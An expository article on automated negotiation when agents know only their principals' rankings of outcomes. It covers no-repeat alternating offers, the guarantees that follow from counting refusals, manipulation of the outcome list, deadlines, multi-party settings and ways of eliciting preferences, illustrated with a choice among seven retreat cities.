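# Alternating-offers negotiation by AI agents that know only rankings

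## Bargaining when only rankings are known

In automated negotiation, computer agents bargain on behalf of people or organisations, called their principals. The person or agent on the other side is the counterparty. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, observe that most such agents rely on a utility function, which gives every possible deal a number for how much the principal values it. Those numbers are hard to get from people. A ranking of the deals from best to worst is usually easier to get, and an agent may have to bargain with only that ranking, against a counterparty whose preferences it does not know.

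Suppose two colleagues, A and B, must agree on one of seven cities for a company retreat, and each sends an agent. The colleagues rank the cities as follows.

| Place | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Tokyo |
| 2 | Los Angeles | London |
| 3 | London | Paris |
| 4 | Tokyo | Los Angeles |
| 5 | New York | Buenos Aires |
| 6 | Buenos Aires | Rome |
| 7 | Rome | New York |

Neither ranking has ties, and both colleagues prefer any of the seven cities to no agreement. The rankings come from an experiment by Hazon et al. in which people saw both columns and negotiated over the cities. In the harder version of the problem, each agent sees only its own principal's column.

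### Rankings, utilities and priors

A ranking expresses ordinal preferences, meaning that it shows which of any two cities A prefers but not by how much. A might love Paris and find the other six barely tolerable, or might be content with any of the first four and dread the last three, and would give the agent the same list in both cases. A cardinal utility function distinguishes these cases because the gaps between its numbers represent strength of preference. Designers of negotiating agents often convert a ranking into such numbers, for example by giving seven points to the first city and one to the last. Any other numbers that fall from top to bottom would fit the ranking equally well, so the agent is bargaining on the designer's assumption about the gaps.

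The list of deals is also finite. Classical bargaining theory usually assumes a continuous range of deals, such as all the ways of dividing a sum of money, though even money has a smallest unit. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018), in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, give everyday cases that do not fit this assumption: two managers choosing among a few job candidates, or a couple choosing among a few apartments.

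The agent also doesn't know B's ranking, which could be any of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven cities. An agent that had handled hundreds of similar negotiations could use its records to estimate a prior, which is a probability distribution over those rankings, and then work out how likely B is to accept Paris. An agent that meets a stranger once, over a list of deals drawn up for the occasion, has no records from which to estimate a prior.

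Treating all 5,040 rankings as equally likely does not avoid this problem, because it is itself a strong assumption about B. It implies that A's tastes are no guide to B's, although people often like and dislike the same places. In the example, both colleagues rank the same four cities highest, which would happen by chance only one time in 35. Hazon and colleagues therefore analyse a setting in which neither party has any prior. The only useful fact both parties share is the number of deals on the list.

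Even with a good prior, an agent that has only a ranking for its own side cannot always compare proposals that involve chance. Suppose one proposal offers a 60 per cent chance of Paris and a 40 per cent chance of Tokyo, while another makes London certain. If A ranks London between the two, the agent cannot tell from the ranking whether the gamble is worth taking.

### Where bargaining theory uses numbers

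In the first formal theory of bargaining, utilities come from choices between gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, defined utility over what he called anticipations, which may be certain or depend on chance. A man who knows that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac has an anticipation of half of each. If his choices among anticipations are consistent in certain ways, each can be assigned a number so that a gamble's number is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers. For example, if Tokyo is set at 0 and Paris at 1 on A's scale, and A finds London for certain exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of Tokyo, then London has utility 0.7. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer.

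Nash then set the utility of no agreement to zero for both sides and imposed conditions on a reasonable solution. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, the two should gain equally. If the parties would choose a certain deal, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two utility gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

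The rule does not determine an outcome when the input is a pair of rankings. The table below gives two sets of invented utilities for the top four cities, both consistent with the rankings of A and B.

| City | A, first set | B, first set | Product | A, second set | B, second set | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Los Angeles | 9 | 3 | 27 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
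| London | 8 | 9 | 72 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Tokyo | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Nash's solution is London with the first set and Paris with the second, and allowing gambles between cities changes neither answer. Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, so an agent in the same position as A's agent would lack two of the inputs Nash's solution requires.

The other classical model, Ariel Rubinstein's (1982), is closer to the present problem. Two players divide a cake by making offers in turn, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each would rather have a given share sooner than later. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, contrast this model, where the result depends on patience, with Nash's theory, where it depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose both players value a share in proportion to its size, and a delay of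 one round multiplies its value by δ, a number below 1. The first proposer can then keep a share x and offer the other player a share worth as much to her as refusing and proposing next. That means 1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent, and the players agree at once.

Although it uses δ, this model rests on ordinal preferences. Rubinstein's conditions concern only which of two dated deals a player prefers, such as half the cake today or 60 per cent next week, and involve no gambles. The utilities are a convenient way to represent that order. Binmore and colleagues point out that a given player's δ can be set anywhere between 0 and 1 if the rest of the utility function is adjusted to match.

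But a ranking of dated deals contains far more information than a ranking of deals. It includes how much of the cake a player would give up to avoid a round's delay, which A's list of cities doesn't show. The model also depends on a finely divisible cake. Binmore and colleagues note that if the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and δ is above 0.99 for both, any division can be an equilibrium. Seven cities are a much coarser set than a hundred cents. The players also still need to know each other's preferences.

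No-repeat alternating offers, the procedure studied for rankings, keeps Rubinstein's turn-taking but removes the penalty for delay. The parties take turns proposing deals, no deal may be proposed twice, and the last one left becomes the agreement. Bargaining ends because the list of possible deals shrinks, rather than because the parties are impatient.

### Efficiency and reasoning backwards

Some standard tools of bargaining theory still work when only rankings are known. A deal is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other deal on the list is better for one party and at least as good for the other. Los Angeles is inefficient, since both A and B prefer Paris. New York, Buenos Aires and Rome are also inefficient, which leaves Paris, London and Tokyo. Checking efficiency requires both rankings but no utilities. An agent that knows only its own principal's ranking can be sure of only one efficient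 deal, the principal's first choice, because any other deal would make the principal worse off.

A strategy specifies what to propose and which proposals to accept after every possible sequence of earlier proposals and refusals, including sequences that the strategy would never produce. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither party could gain by changing its strategy while the other party keeps its own. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium from every point in the negotiation onwards, including points that play would never reach.

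The stricter requirement eliminates empty threats. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The incumbent would most like the newcomer to stay out, but prefers cooperating to fighting if it enters. A threat to fight might keep out a newcomer that believed it, and the two plans, to stay out and to fight any entry, would then be a Nash equilibrium. They are not subgame-perfect, because the incumbent would have no reason to fight once the newcomer had entered. The argument uses only each firm's ranking of the three results, so it also applies to agents that have only rankings.

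In a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria by starting at the end of the game and working back. *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* explains that every solution found this way is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that every subgame-perfect equilibrium can be found this way.

Suppose that only Paris and London are on the list and that A's agent proposes first.

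- If it proposes Paris, B's agent can accept, or can refuse and so make London the deal. B prefers London, so B's agent refuses.
- If it proposes London, a refusal would leave Paris. B's agent accepts.

The deal is London in both cases. With two outcomes, the second party always gets the one it prefers, regardless of the first proposal.

If Tokyo is added, A's agent proposes one of three cities, and if B's agent refuses, two remain. B's agent must then propose one of those two, so A's agent is in the second party's position and gets whichever it prefers. Refusing Paris therefore leads to London, while refusing London or Tokyo leads to Paris. B's agent would refuse Paris, which it likes less than London, and accept either of the others. A's agent can therefore bring about London or Tokyo, and it chooses London. Hazon and colleagues use the same reasoning, extending the result from each list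 to a list with one more option, to prove that the procedure has exactly one subgame-perfect result for a list of any length, provided that neither party's ranking has ties.

At two points in this reasoning, A's agent needed B's ranking to predict how B's agent would respond. B's agent needed only B's own ranking to answer in the two-city game. When an agent has no information about the other side, the central question is how much it can secure without such predictions.

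### The history of the procedure

The economist Nejat Anbarci introduced the procedure in 1993 under the name Voting by Alternating Offers and Vetoes. According to Hazon and colleagues, he worked out its possible equilibrium results when each party knows the other's ranking, and his analysis implied that the result is unique and efficient. In 2006 he identified that result exactly and gave an algorithm for reaching it. He also showed that the result approaches the equal area rule as the number of deals grows without limit and the deals spread evenly over the possible pairs of utilities. The equal area rule is an older cardinal solution that chooses the deal by dividing the set of possible utility pairs into two equal areas.

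Erlich and colleagues replaced Anbarci's algorithm with simpler strategies. The strategies' computing time grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the algorithm's grows at least with the square of the length. They were also the first to analyze the no-information case, in which neither party knows the other's ranking. The 2024 article extended that work with an experiment on 150 people, who knew both rankings and bargained with each other or with an automated agent. The article left tests of the no-information case to future work.

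Other researchers had studied rules that choose a deal from two rankings. One of these, the rational compromise, moves down both lists one place at a time until some deal has appeared on both. Erlich and colleagues object that such rules suit cooperative settings, or ones where a central authority can make the parties follow the steps. Two agents that serve rival principals have no such authority over them, and each may depart from the rule whenever that helps its own side. No-repeat alternating offers instead lets each agent propose any remaining deal.

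### What could count as a good deal

Without utilities, an agent's designer has to decide what the agent should aim for. The most cautious aim is a guaranteed rank, meaning the worst place on the principal's list that the agent may have to accept if the counterparty plays as harmfully as it can. This aim requires no knowledge of the other side, but it can lead to an outcome that is worse for both sides than another they could have chosen. For example, if A's agent agrees to Los Angeles, it has secured its principal's second choice, even though both sides would have preferred Paris.

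Efficiency rules out that kind of waste but does not determine who gains. Tokyo is as efficient as Paris, though it gives B its first choice and A its fourth. One way to judge fairness is to compare the ranks that the worse-off party gives each outcome. Paris gives A its first choice and B its third, while London gives A its third and B its second. The two tie on this measure because the worse-off party gets its third choice in both, and both do better than Tokyo. This measure treats A's third choice and B's third choice as equivalent, but the rankings don't show that they matter equally to the people concerned.

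A designer might care most about total value, the sum of what the deal is worth to both sides. Measuring it requires even more information than Nash's theory did, because we can add A's utility to B's only if both are on a common scale. Suppose the utilities in the table above are on such a scale. London then has the higher total in the first set, at 17 against 14 for Paris, while Paris has the higher total in the second, at 18 against 13 for London. The rankings are the same in both sets, so a deterministic procedure that uses only rankings must choose the same deal both times, and will miss the higher total at least once.

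## The rules of the procedure and what they guarantee

In no-repeat alternating offers, both parties see the full list of outcomes, and each ranks the outcomes without ties. One party proposes an outcome. The other can accept it, which ends the talks, or refuse it, which removes it from the list permanently. The party that refused then proposes one of the remaining outcomes. When only one outcome remains, it becomes the deal, so a list of m outcomes allows at most m rounds.

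The last step works because both parties prefer any outcome on the list to no deal, so neither has a reason to refuse the last outcome. Hazon and colleagues also rule out lotteries, so an agent cannot propose a coin toss between Paris and Tokyo. Otherwise, the agents may propose outcomes in any order.

Suppose A's agent proposes Paris first. If B's agent refuses, neither agent can propose Paris again, even if the remaining cities turn out to suit both colleagues less. Proposing a favourite is therefore risky, and so is refusing a decent proposal in the hope of a better one.

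### Counting refusals

If there are seven cities and A's agent goes first, it proposes in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B's agent proposes in rounds 2, 4 and 6. B's agent can refuse in rounds 1, 3 and 5, but not in round 7, when only one city remains. A's agent can refuse in rounds 2, 4 and 6. Each agent can therefore refuse three times, which is enough to block its principal's three lowest-ranked cities.

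A's bottom three cities, New York, Buenos Aires and Rome, form A's refusable set, and the other four form A's guaranteed set. A's agent can secure a city from the guaranteed set by never proposing one of the bottom three, refusing them whenever B's agent proposes them, and accepting anything else. If either agent accepts a proposal, the deal is then one of A's top four. If the talks run to the last round, A's agent has refused each of the bottom three once, so none of them can be the city that remains.

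Hazon and colleagues present this count as a lemma about two rational parties, but the guarantee holds however B's agent behaves, even if it is careless or malicious. They also prove that no strategy can guarantee A more without knowledge of B.

When the list has an even number of options, one agent can refuse more often than the other. With six cities, B's agent can refuse in rounds 1, 3 and 5, but A's agent can refuse only in rounds 2 and 4, because round 6 is the last and allows no refusal.

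| Outcomes on the list | First proposer's refusals | Other party's refusals | First proposer is sure of | Other party is sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | top 4 | top 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | top 4 | top 3 |
| m, odd | (m − 1)/2 | (m − 1)/2 | top (m + 1)/2 | top (m + 1)/2 |
| m, even | m/2 − 1 | m/2 | top m/2 + 1 | top m/2 |

The extra refusal can change which cities neither agent can block. With Rome removed from the retreat list, six cities remain. If A's agent goes first, it can block New York and Buenos Aires, while B's agent can block those two and Los Angeles. That leaves Paris, London and Tokyo. If B's agent goes first, A's agent has the extra refusal and can also block Tokyo, but B's agent can no longer block Los Angeles. That leaves Paris, London and Los Angeles.

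The jointly acceptable set consists of the outcomes in both parties' guaranteed sets. It is never empty, because the parties have m − 1 refusals between them and the list has m outcomes. If their refusable sets don't overlap, exactly one outcome is jointly acceptable. Each outcome that the refusable sets share adds one to this number, so the jointly acceptable set always has one more outcome than the overlap. A and B dislike the same three of the seven cities, so the other four are jointly acceptable.

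Real parties overlap less than that. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2012) examined 750 disputes between public employers and unions in New Jersey, in which each side struck three names from a list of seven arbitrators. The two sides had no strike in common in 13 per cent of cases, one in 50 per cent, two in 34 per cent and all three in 3 per cent. Random strikes would have given about 11, 51, 34 and 3 per cent, so the two sides' strikes were close to unrelated, even though employers and unions have opposed interests. The strikes may not show each side's true bottom three, since a party can gain by striking strategically. Taken at face value, they suggest that two guaranteed sets drawn from a list of seven will usually have two or three outcomes in common.

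### Why the refusals come one at a time

The New Jersey parties struck names simultaneously, under a procedure that de Clippel and colleagues call veto-rank. Each party receives an odd number of names, strikes just under half of them, and ranks the rest. The winner is the name with the lowest sum of ranks among those that neither party struck. Each party has as many strikes as it would have refusals in no-repeat alternating offers, and a party that strikes the names it likes least gets the same guarantee.

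Striking the lowest-ranked names is often a waste. Suppose both colleagues use veto-rank honestly for the retreat. Both strike New York, Buenos Aires and Rome, and Paris wins with a rank sum of 4, against 5 for London, 5 for Tokyo and 6 for Los Angeles. But if B expects A to strike those three, B can strike Paris, Los Angeles and London instead, leaving only Tokyo. A can likewise strike Los Angeles, London and Tokyo. If both do this, they strike all four cities they like. If each then ranks the remaining cities honestly, Buenos Aires wins, which A ranks sixth and B fifth.

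De Clippel and colleagues prove that every simultaneous procedure has such problems for some rankings. For those rankings, it either has no equilibrium in which the parties choose without randomizing, or has one that is inefficient or gives some party less than its middle choice. Taking turns helps because each party sees what the other has already done. In no-repeat alternating offers, an agent refuses only outcomes that the other side has proposed.

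Some arbitration agencies use another sequential procedure, alternate strikes, in which the parties take turns removing names from a list until the one person left becomes the arbitrator. With seven names, each party makes three strikes, so each is again guaranteed one of its top four choices. A party can directly strike a name it dislikes, whereas in no-repeat alternating offers an outcome leaves the list only after one party proposes it and the other refuses it.

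### The power to write the list

The guarantee depends on how many outcomes there are, and therefore on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the retreat list contains only Paris, London and Tokyo. A ranks them in that order, B ranks them in reverse, and each agent has one refusal. A's agent can block Tokyo and B's agent can block Paris, so the deal is London.

Now suppose A writes the list and replaces the entry for Paris with separate entries for Paris in May, June and July. A slightly prefers the earlier dates and B the later ones, so their rankings are still exact opposites.

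| Place | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris in May | Tokyo |
| 2 | Paris in June | London |
| 3 | Paris in July | Paris in July |
| 4 | London | Paris in June |
| 5 | Tokyo | Paris in May |

Each agent now has two refusals. A's agent can block both London and Tokyo, while B's agent can block only two of the three dates in Paris, so the deal is Paris in July. Nobody's view of the cities has changed, but B now gets what was previously the worst outcome on the list instead of a second choice.

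When the rankings are exact opposites and the list has an odd length, the deal is always the middle entry. Adding near-copies of an outcome moves the middle towards it. A can try this without knowing B's ranking, because A only has to add near-copies of its own favourite.

Echenique and Núñez (2026) prove a related result in *Compromise by "multimatum"* for choices from an infinite range of policies. They score each policy for each party by the share of all policies that the party likes no better than that one, and choose the policy whose lower score is highest. These shares depend on how much weight each region of the range is given. Changing the weights can make any efficient policy the compromise, as long as it isn't either party's favourite. Their model doesn't cover a list of seven cities, but listing Paris three times has much the same effect as tripling its weight.

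Outcomes that nobody wants also change what the procedure guarantees. Adding New York and Rome to the original list of Paris, London and Tokyo gives each agent a second refusal, but each then needs both refusals to keep out the new cities. A's agent can no longer be sure of avoiding Tokyo, nor B's agent of avoiding Paris. A long list of implausible outcomes can therefore leave each party with no guarantee against the outcomes it was worried about.

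No-repeat alternating offers is only partly immune to the removal of inefficient alternatives. In the retreat example, when both agents know both rankings and A's agent goes first, equilibrium play on the full list leads to Paris. But if the parties remove Los Angeles, which is inefficient, London moves up to second place in A's ranking and becomes the equilibrium deal. Anbarci (2006), in *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, was more optimistic and favoured the procedure over alternate strikes on the grounds that "bad" alternatives do not affect its result. De Clippel and colleagues describe this property as immunity to the removal of inefficient candidates.

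Adding an outcome that both parties rank last can change the deal if the same party always goes first. In the two-city game between Paris and London, A's agent goes first and the deal is London. If Rome, which both parties rank last, joins the list, A's agent can open with Rome. B's agent refuses and then has to propose one of the other two cities, which lets A's agent secure Paris. Adding such outcomes does not change the set of deals that are possible when either party might go first.

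Several methods limit this power, but none removes it completely. A neutral body can write the list, as arbitration agencies do when they send both parties the same names and résumés. It may still tilt the list by accident, for example by listing hotels rather than cities when Paris has the most hotels. Each party can instead nominate the same number of options, but this protects them only if both use their nominations in the same way. If B nominates cities in good faith while A nominates several dates in Paris, the list tilts towards A.

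A more mechanical safeguard is to build the list from a grid. If the dates matter, the list can pair every city with every month, so three cities and three months make nine entries. If A and B care mainly about the city, rank the cities in opposite orders, and have the same opposite tastes in dates as before, the middle entry is now London in June. The grid stops one party from adding extra entries for a single city, though someone still has to choose which cities and months go into it. The parties could also merge near-copies, for example by agreeing on a city first and the date afterwards, but then they have to agree on which outcomes are near-copies.

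### Deadlines

Suppose the parties have seven cities to choose from but the talks must end after two rounds. A's agent proposes in round 1. If it proposes Tokyo, B's favourite, B's agent accepts. If it proposes any other city, B's agent can refuse and then propose Tokyo in round 2. A's agent must accept, because a refusal would mean no retreat. B gets Tokyo either way, so A no longer has its guarantee.

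Hazon and colleagues note that their lemma fails whenever the negotiation must end in fewer rounds than there are outcomes. The last proposer can then choose among several remaining outcomes, and the other party has to accept its choice, whereas in the full procedure only one outcome is left to propose.

A version of the counting argument shows how much each party loses. If the party that proposes last makes k proposals in all, it can propose its top k outcomes one at a time and accept any of them that the other party proposes. The other party cannot refuse the last proposal, so the deal must be one of those k outcomes. The other party can refuse k − 1 proposals before the final round, so it can rule out only its bottom k − 1 outcomes. For seven outcomes, with A's agent going first, this gives the following guarantees.

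| Rounds allowed | Last proposer | Last proposer is sure of | Other party is sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | top 4 | top 4 |
| 6 | B | top 3 | top 5 |
| 5 | A | top 3 | top 5 |
| 4 | B | top 2 | top 6 |
| 3 | A | top 2 | top 6 |
| 2 | B | its favourite | nothing better than its last choice |

Losing even one round gives an advantage to the party that proposes last. If the parties have time for only five rounds, they would do better to shorten the list to five outcomes before they start. Each would then be guaranteed one of its top three outcomes on the shorter list.

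Other procedures keep talks short without giving the last proposer so much power. In the shortlisting procedure that de Clippel and colleagues study, one party names just over half of the outcomes and the other picks one of them. With seven cities, the first party can shortlist its own top four, and any shortlist of four must include at least one of the other party's top four. Each party can therefore still guarantee itself one of its top four cities, and the procedure takes only two moves. But shortlisting favours a first party that knows both rankings. B's agent could shortlist Tokyo, New York, Buenos Aires and Rome, and A's agent would pick Tokyo.

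In the procedure that Echenique and Núñez propose, the first party offers a set of outcomes. The second party picks one of them or replies with a set of its own, from which the first party must choose. The second party's set must be at least as large as the first party's. Without this condition, the second party could offer only its favourite outcome and would hold all the bargaining power.

The size condition also protects both colleagues when applied to the seven cities, although the theorem concerns an infinite range of outcomes. If A's agent offers A's top four, B's agent must either pick one of them or reply with at least four cities, and any four of the seven include at least one of A's top four. B has the same protection, because if A's agent offers four or more cities, B's agent can find one of B's top four among them, and if A's agent offers fewer, B's agent can reply with the same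 number of B's favourites.

### Walking away

The procedure originally did not force anyone to accept the last outcome. In Anbarci's *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution* (1993), a separate disagreement outcome takes effect if the parties veto everything on the list. This makes no difference to rational parties if both prefer every listed outcome to disagreement, but it matters a great deal otherwise.

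Suppose A is negotiating with another colleague, C, who would go to New York, Buenos Aires or Rome but would rather cancel the retreat than go anywhere else. A's agent follows the strategy for securing one of A's top four cities and refuses all three cities that C would accept. The remaining city is one of A's top four, but C's agent refuses it, so there is no retreat. A likes that outcome less than any of the seven cities and would have been better off accepting New York.

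Binding both parties to the last outcome prevents this, but it can force a principal into a deal that is worse than nothing. If A would rather cancel than go to Tokyo, the guarantee of a top-four city isn't enough, because Tokyo is one of the four. Adding "no retreat" to the list as an eighth outcome doesn't solve the problem. If A's agent goes first, it has three refusals, which are too few to rule out the four cities A ranks below "no retreat".

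The parties could instead remove every outcome that either of them considers worse than no deal, and negotiate over the rest. The original assumption then holds for everything on the list, but each party has a reason to exaggerate how many outcomes it finds unacceptable. If A claims that only Paris is better than cancelling, and B's agent believes it, Paris is the only city left. B cannot check the claim against A's ranking of the seven cities, because the ranking doesn't show which cities A considers worse than cancelling. If both parties exaggerate, they may remove every city and lose a deal that both wanted.

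### More than two parties

In a negotiation among three parties, unlike one between two, the designer has to decide what happens when one party accepts a proposal and another refuses it. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes two arrangements for reaching a joint agreement. In one, each agent in turn can make a new bid, accept the most recent bid or walk away. In the other, all the agents make bids and then vote on them, and no agent can walk away.

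With three parties, requiring everyone's consent does not preserve the two-party guarantee. Suppose A, B and a third colleague, D, choose among Paris, London and Tokyo, and any single refusal removes a city. A's agent proposes Paris, and B's agent refuses it. B's agent then proposes London, which A's agent accepts but D's agent refuses. That leaves Tokyo, A's last choice. In the two-party version, A's acceptance of London would have ended the talks. Majority voting does not protect A either, because B and D can vote for Tokyo together.

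Hazon and colleagues say only that their lemma need not hold for several parties and that whether it does depends on the acceptance rule. But no acceptance rule can guarantee every party an outcome in the top half of its ranking. If three parties must choose between Paris, London and Tokyo, and each ranks a different city last, any deal gives one of them its last choice. More generally, if each of n parties can always block its bottom k outcomes, n × k must be less than the number of outcomes, m. Otherwise, some sets of rankings would let the parties block every outcome. With seven outcomes, three parties can block at most two each. If they take turns striking a city until each has struck two, each party is sure of getting one of its top five.

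### Settling the rules before talks begin

For two parties, the designer must first decide who may add outcomes and when the list closes. Arbitration agencies favour lists with an odd number of names, according to de Clippel and colleagues. An odd list gives both parties guarantees of equal size, but the order of play still matters. With all seven cities on the list and both rankings known, equilibrium play leads to Paris if A's agent goes first and to London if B's agent does. De Clippel and colleagues suggest tossing a coin for the first move. The toss should come after the list closes, because a party that knows who will go first can gain by adding one more unwanted city, as A did with Rome.

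If the talks need a deadline, a time limit on each move is safer than a cap on the number of rounds. A late reply can count as a refusal. A late proposal is harder to handle, because letting an agent pass instead of proposing would give it extra refusals. If B's agent passed in round 2, A's agent would have to propose again, and B's agent could refuse again without having offered anything. To prevent this, the system could propose a randomly chosen remaining outcome for the late agent.

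The ban on repeats requires a fixed list with a separate label for each entry, and a record of refusals that both agents can see. Otherwise B's agent could propose Tokyo again as "Tokyo, with a better hotel", and A's agent would have to use another refusal on a city it had already refused. The software that runs the negotiation can enforce the ban by rejecting any proposal that isn't still on the list.

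Software alone cannot make the principals honour the last outcome. Both must commit to the whole list in advance and authorize their agents to accept anything on it. If A's agent must ask A to approve the final city, A has one more refusal than B, and B's guarantee is no longer secure.

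## Obtaining a usable ranking from the principal

An agent can secure the guarantee without a full ranking. To guarantee one of A's top four cities, A's agent only has to know which three to refuse. It doesn't need to know whether A likes Rome less than Buenos Aires, because it refuses both. The order matters only within the top four, where the agent uses it to choose what to propose first. If the list has an even number of outcomes and a coin toss will determine who starts, the agent also needs to know which outcome lies at the boundary, because the toss determines whether it can refuse that outcome.

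A can name three cities to avoid in a single answer, but an agent that may only ask which of two cities A prefers needs more questions. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the rankings still possible. Finding A's ranking among the 5,040 possible rankings of seven cities therefore takes at least 13 questions in the worst case, which is log₂(5,040) rounded up. For m outcomes, this minimum is log₂(m!) rounded up, or 62 questions for 20 outcomes. A sorting method called merge insertion never needs more than 13 questions for seven outcomes or 62 for 20. If A has already named the three cities to avoid, ordering the other four takes at most 5 questions.

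Now suppose the colleagues must agree on the city, month, length of stay, hotel and means of travel, with five choices for each. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 packages. Ranking them all could take about 31,800 questions, or 88 hours at ten seconds each. Even splitting them into an upper and a lower half would take at least 3,124 questions, because the answers must link every package to the others.

### Asking about issues instead of packages

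*Negotiating with Qualitative Preferences* (Aydoğan, 2011) recommends conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, for such cases. A CP-net is a diagram with one node for each issue. An arrow from the city to the month means that A's favourite month may depend on the city. Each node has a table that ranks the choices on that issue, with a separate ranking for each combination of choices on the issues that point to it. The rankings hold with everything else equal, so if A prefers May to June for Paris, A prefers any Paris package in May to the same package in June.

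If no issue depends on another, A only has to rank five short lists. Each takes at most 7 questions, so the total is at most 35. If the best month depends on the city, A has to rank the months five times, once for each city, and the maximum rises to 63.

A CP-net makes no assumptions about strength of preference, but it usually gives only a partial order. Suppose A prefers Paris to Tokyo and May to June, whatever else is in the package. Paris in May is then the best of the four combinations and Tokyo in June the worst. The CP-net does not show whether A would rather have Paris in June or Tokyo in May, because that depends on whether the city matters more to A than the month.

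With five issues, most comparisons between packages are left undecided. Take the package with A's third choice on every issue. If the issues are independent, A certainly prefers it to 242 packages and certainly prefers another 242 to it, which leaves 2,640 undecided. In no-repeat alternating offers, each agent could refuse 1,562 of the 3,125 packages. A's 35 answers place 31 packages in the guaranteed set for certain and 31 in the refusable set. Each of the other 3,063 could belong to either set.

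Aydoğan fills the gaps with heuristics that estimate a utility for every package, so the agent can use strategies designed for numerical utilities. Aydoğan tested this by having the agent negotiate with estimates made from a CP-net, then scoring each deal with a numerical version of the same preferences. The best heuristics performed well in a reasonable time. However, their order for the undecided packages comes from the heuristic, not from anything the principal has said.

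### Comparing only a few packages

Another approach is to change the procedure so that most packages never come up. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) puts the issues in random order and lets the agents build a deal one issue at a time. In each round, each agent privately proposes a partial package, such as Paris with everything else open. It chooses the one whose best completion it likes most, out of those it hasn't already proposed. Once both agents have proposed Paris, even in different rounds, the system replaces it with Paris in May, Paris in June and so on. When both have proposed the same complete package, they have a provisional deal. They then check whether another package would make one of them better off and leave the other no worse off.

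Li and colleagues prove that the result is efficient if both agents follow this strategy. They also simulated 500 negotiations for each number of issues, using randomly generated CP-nets. With five issues and up to 3,125 packages, each agent considered 8.56 packages and answered 70.18 comparisons on average. With 25 issues, each considered fewer than 40. Software that already had the whole CP-net answered the comparisons. The protocol saves computing time and keeps each side's preferences private, but the principal still has to supply the CP-net.

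The proof also assumes that the agents propose in their true order of preference. With a single issue, the protocol works like the rational compromise. In the retreat example, A's agent proposes Paris, Los Angeles and London, while B's agent proposes Tokyo, London and Paris. After three rounds both have proposed Paris and London, and the system picks one of the two at random. If A's agent proposes Rome instead of London in the third round, Paris, A's first choice, is the only city that both have proposed. An agent with a good guess about the other side can therefore gain by proposing out of order.

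### Estimating utilities from comparisons

Several methods estimate a utility for every package from a limited number of answers. The approach of Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, assumes that a package's utility is the sum of separate amounts for its city, its month and so on. The principal ranks some of the packages and names the best one of all. For each package ranked directly above another, the agent requires that

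u(higher) + z ≥ u(lower),

where z is an allowance for error that can't be negative. The agent then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints of this kind, to find amounts that make the allowances as small as possible in total. It fixes the utility of the best package at 1, since otherwise it could set every amount to zero.

According to Tsimpoukis and colleagues, a positive allowance reveals a mistaken answer. But their published constraints can fit any set of answers without one, because the agent could give every package a utility of 1. To catch mistakes, a designer has to require a minimum gap between the utilities of neighbouring packages. Even then, a positive allowance need not mean that the principal made a mistake. If a principal prefers May for Paris but June for Tokyo, no utility function that adds separate amounts for city and month can fit, although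 a CP-net can easily represent this preference.

Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that traded electricity. Ranking about 50 of the 7,203 possible deals was enough to reproduce almost the entire order. The method had to estimate only 31 amounts. The simulated users also had additive utilities, so the test shows how the method performs when its main assumption is true. Ranking 50 deals is also a lot to ask of a person, who could need to answer at least 215 questions to sort them from scratch by pairwise comparison.

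For no-repeat alternating offers, the agent can sort the packages by estimated utility and then discard the numbers, so the negotiation requires no cardinal assumption. The order still depends on the assumption that utilities add across issues.

Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag do not assume additivity in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*. Their agent starts with a Gaussian process, which treats the value of each outcome as uncertain and assumes that similar outcomes probably have similar values. The agent asks the principal to compare two outcomes and accepts "no preference" as an answer. Each answer changes the estimates for those two outcomes and for similar ones. The agent then calculates each outcome's expected rank by adding the probabilities that the outcome is at least as good as each outcome on the list.

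The agent asks another question only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. In a simulated test with ten items, it asked 1.82 questions on average when each one reduced the final reward by 3 per cent, and 10.03 when there was no penalty. Fully ranking ten items can take 22 questions. After penalties, the agent's average reward ranged from 6.54 to 7.66 on a scale that ran up to 10, compared with 3.97 to 4.80 for an agent that asked at random. These results come from one invented pair of preferences, so they show little about how many questions a real principal would face.

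This method brings back a cardinal assumption. To choose an offer, the agent multiplies the expected rank by the chance that the other side will accept. This treats every step up the ranking as equally valuable, as the seven-to-one points scale does.

### Competitions that charged for questions

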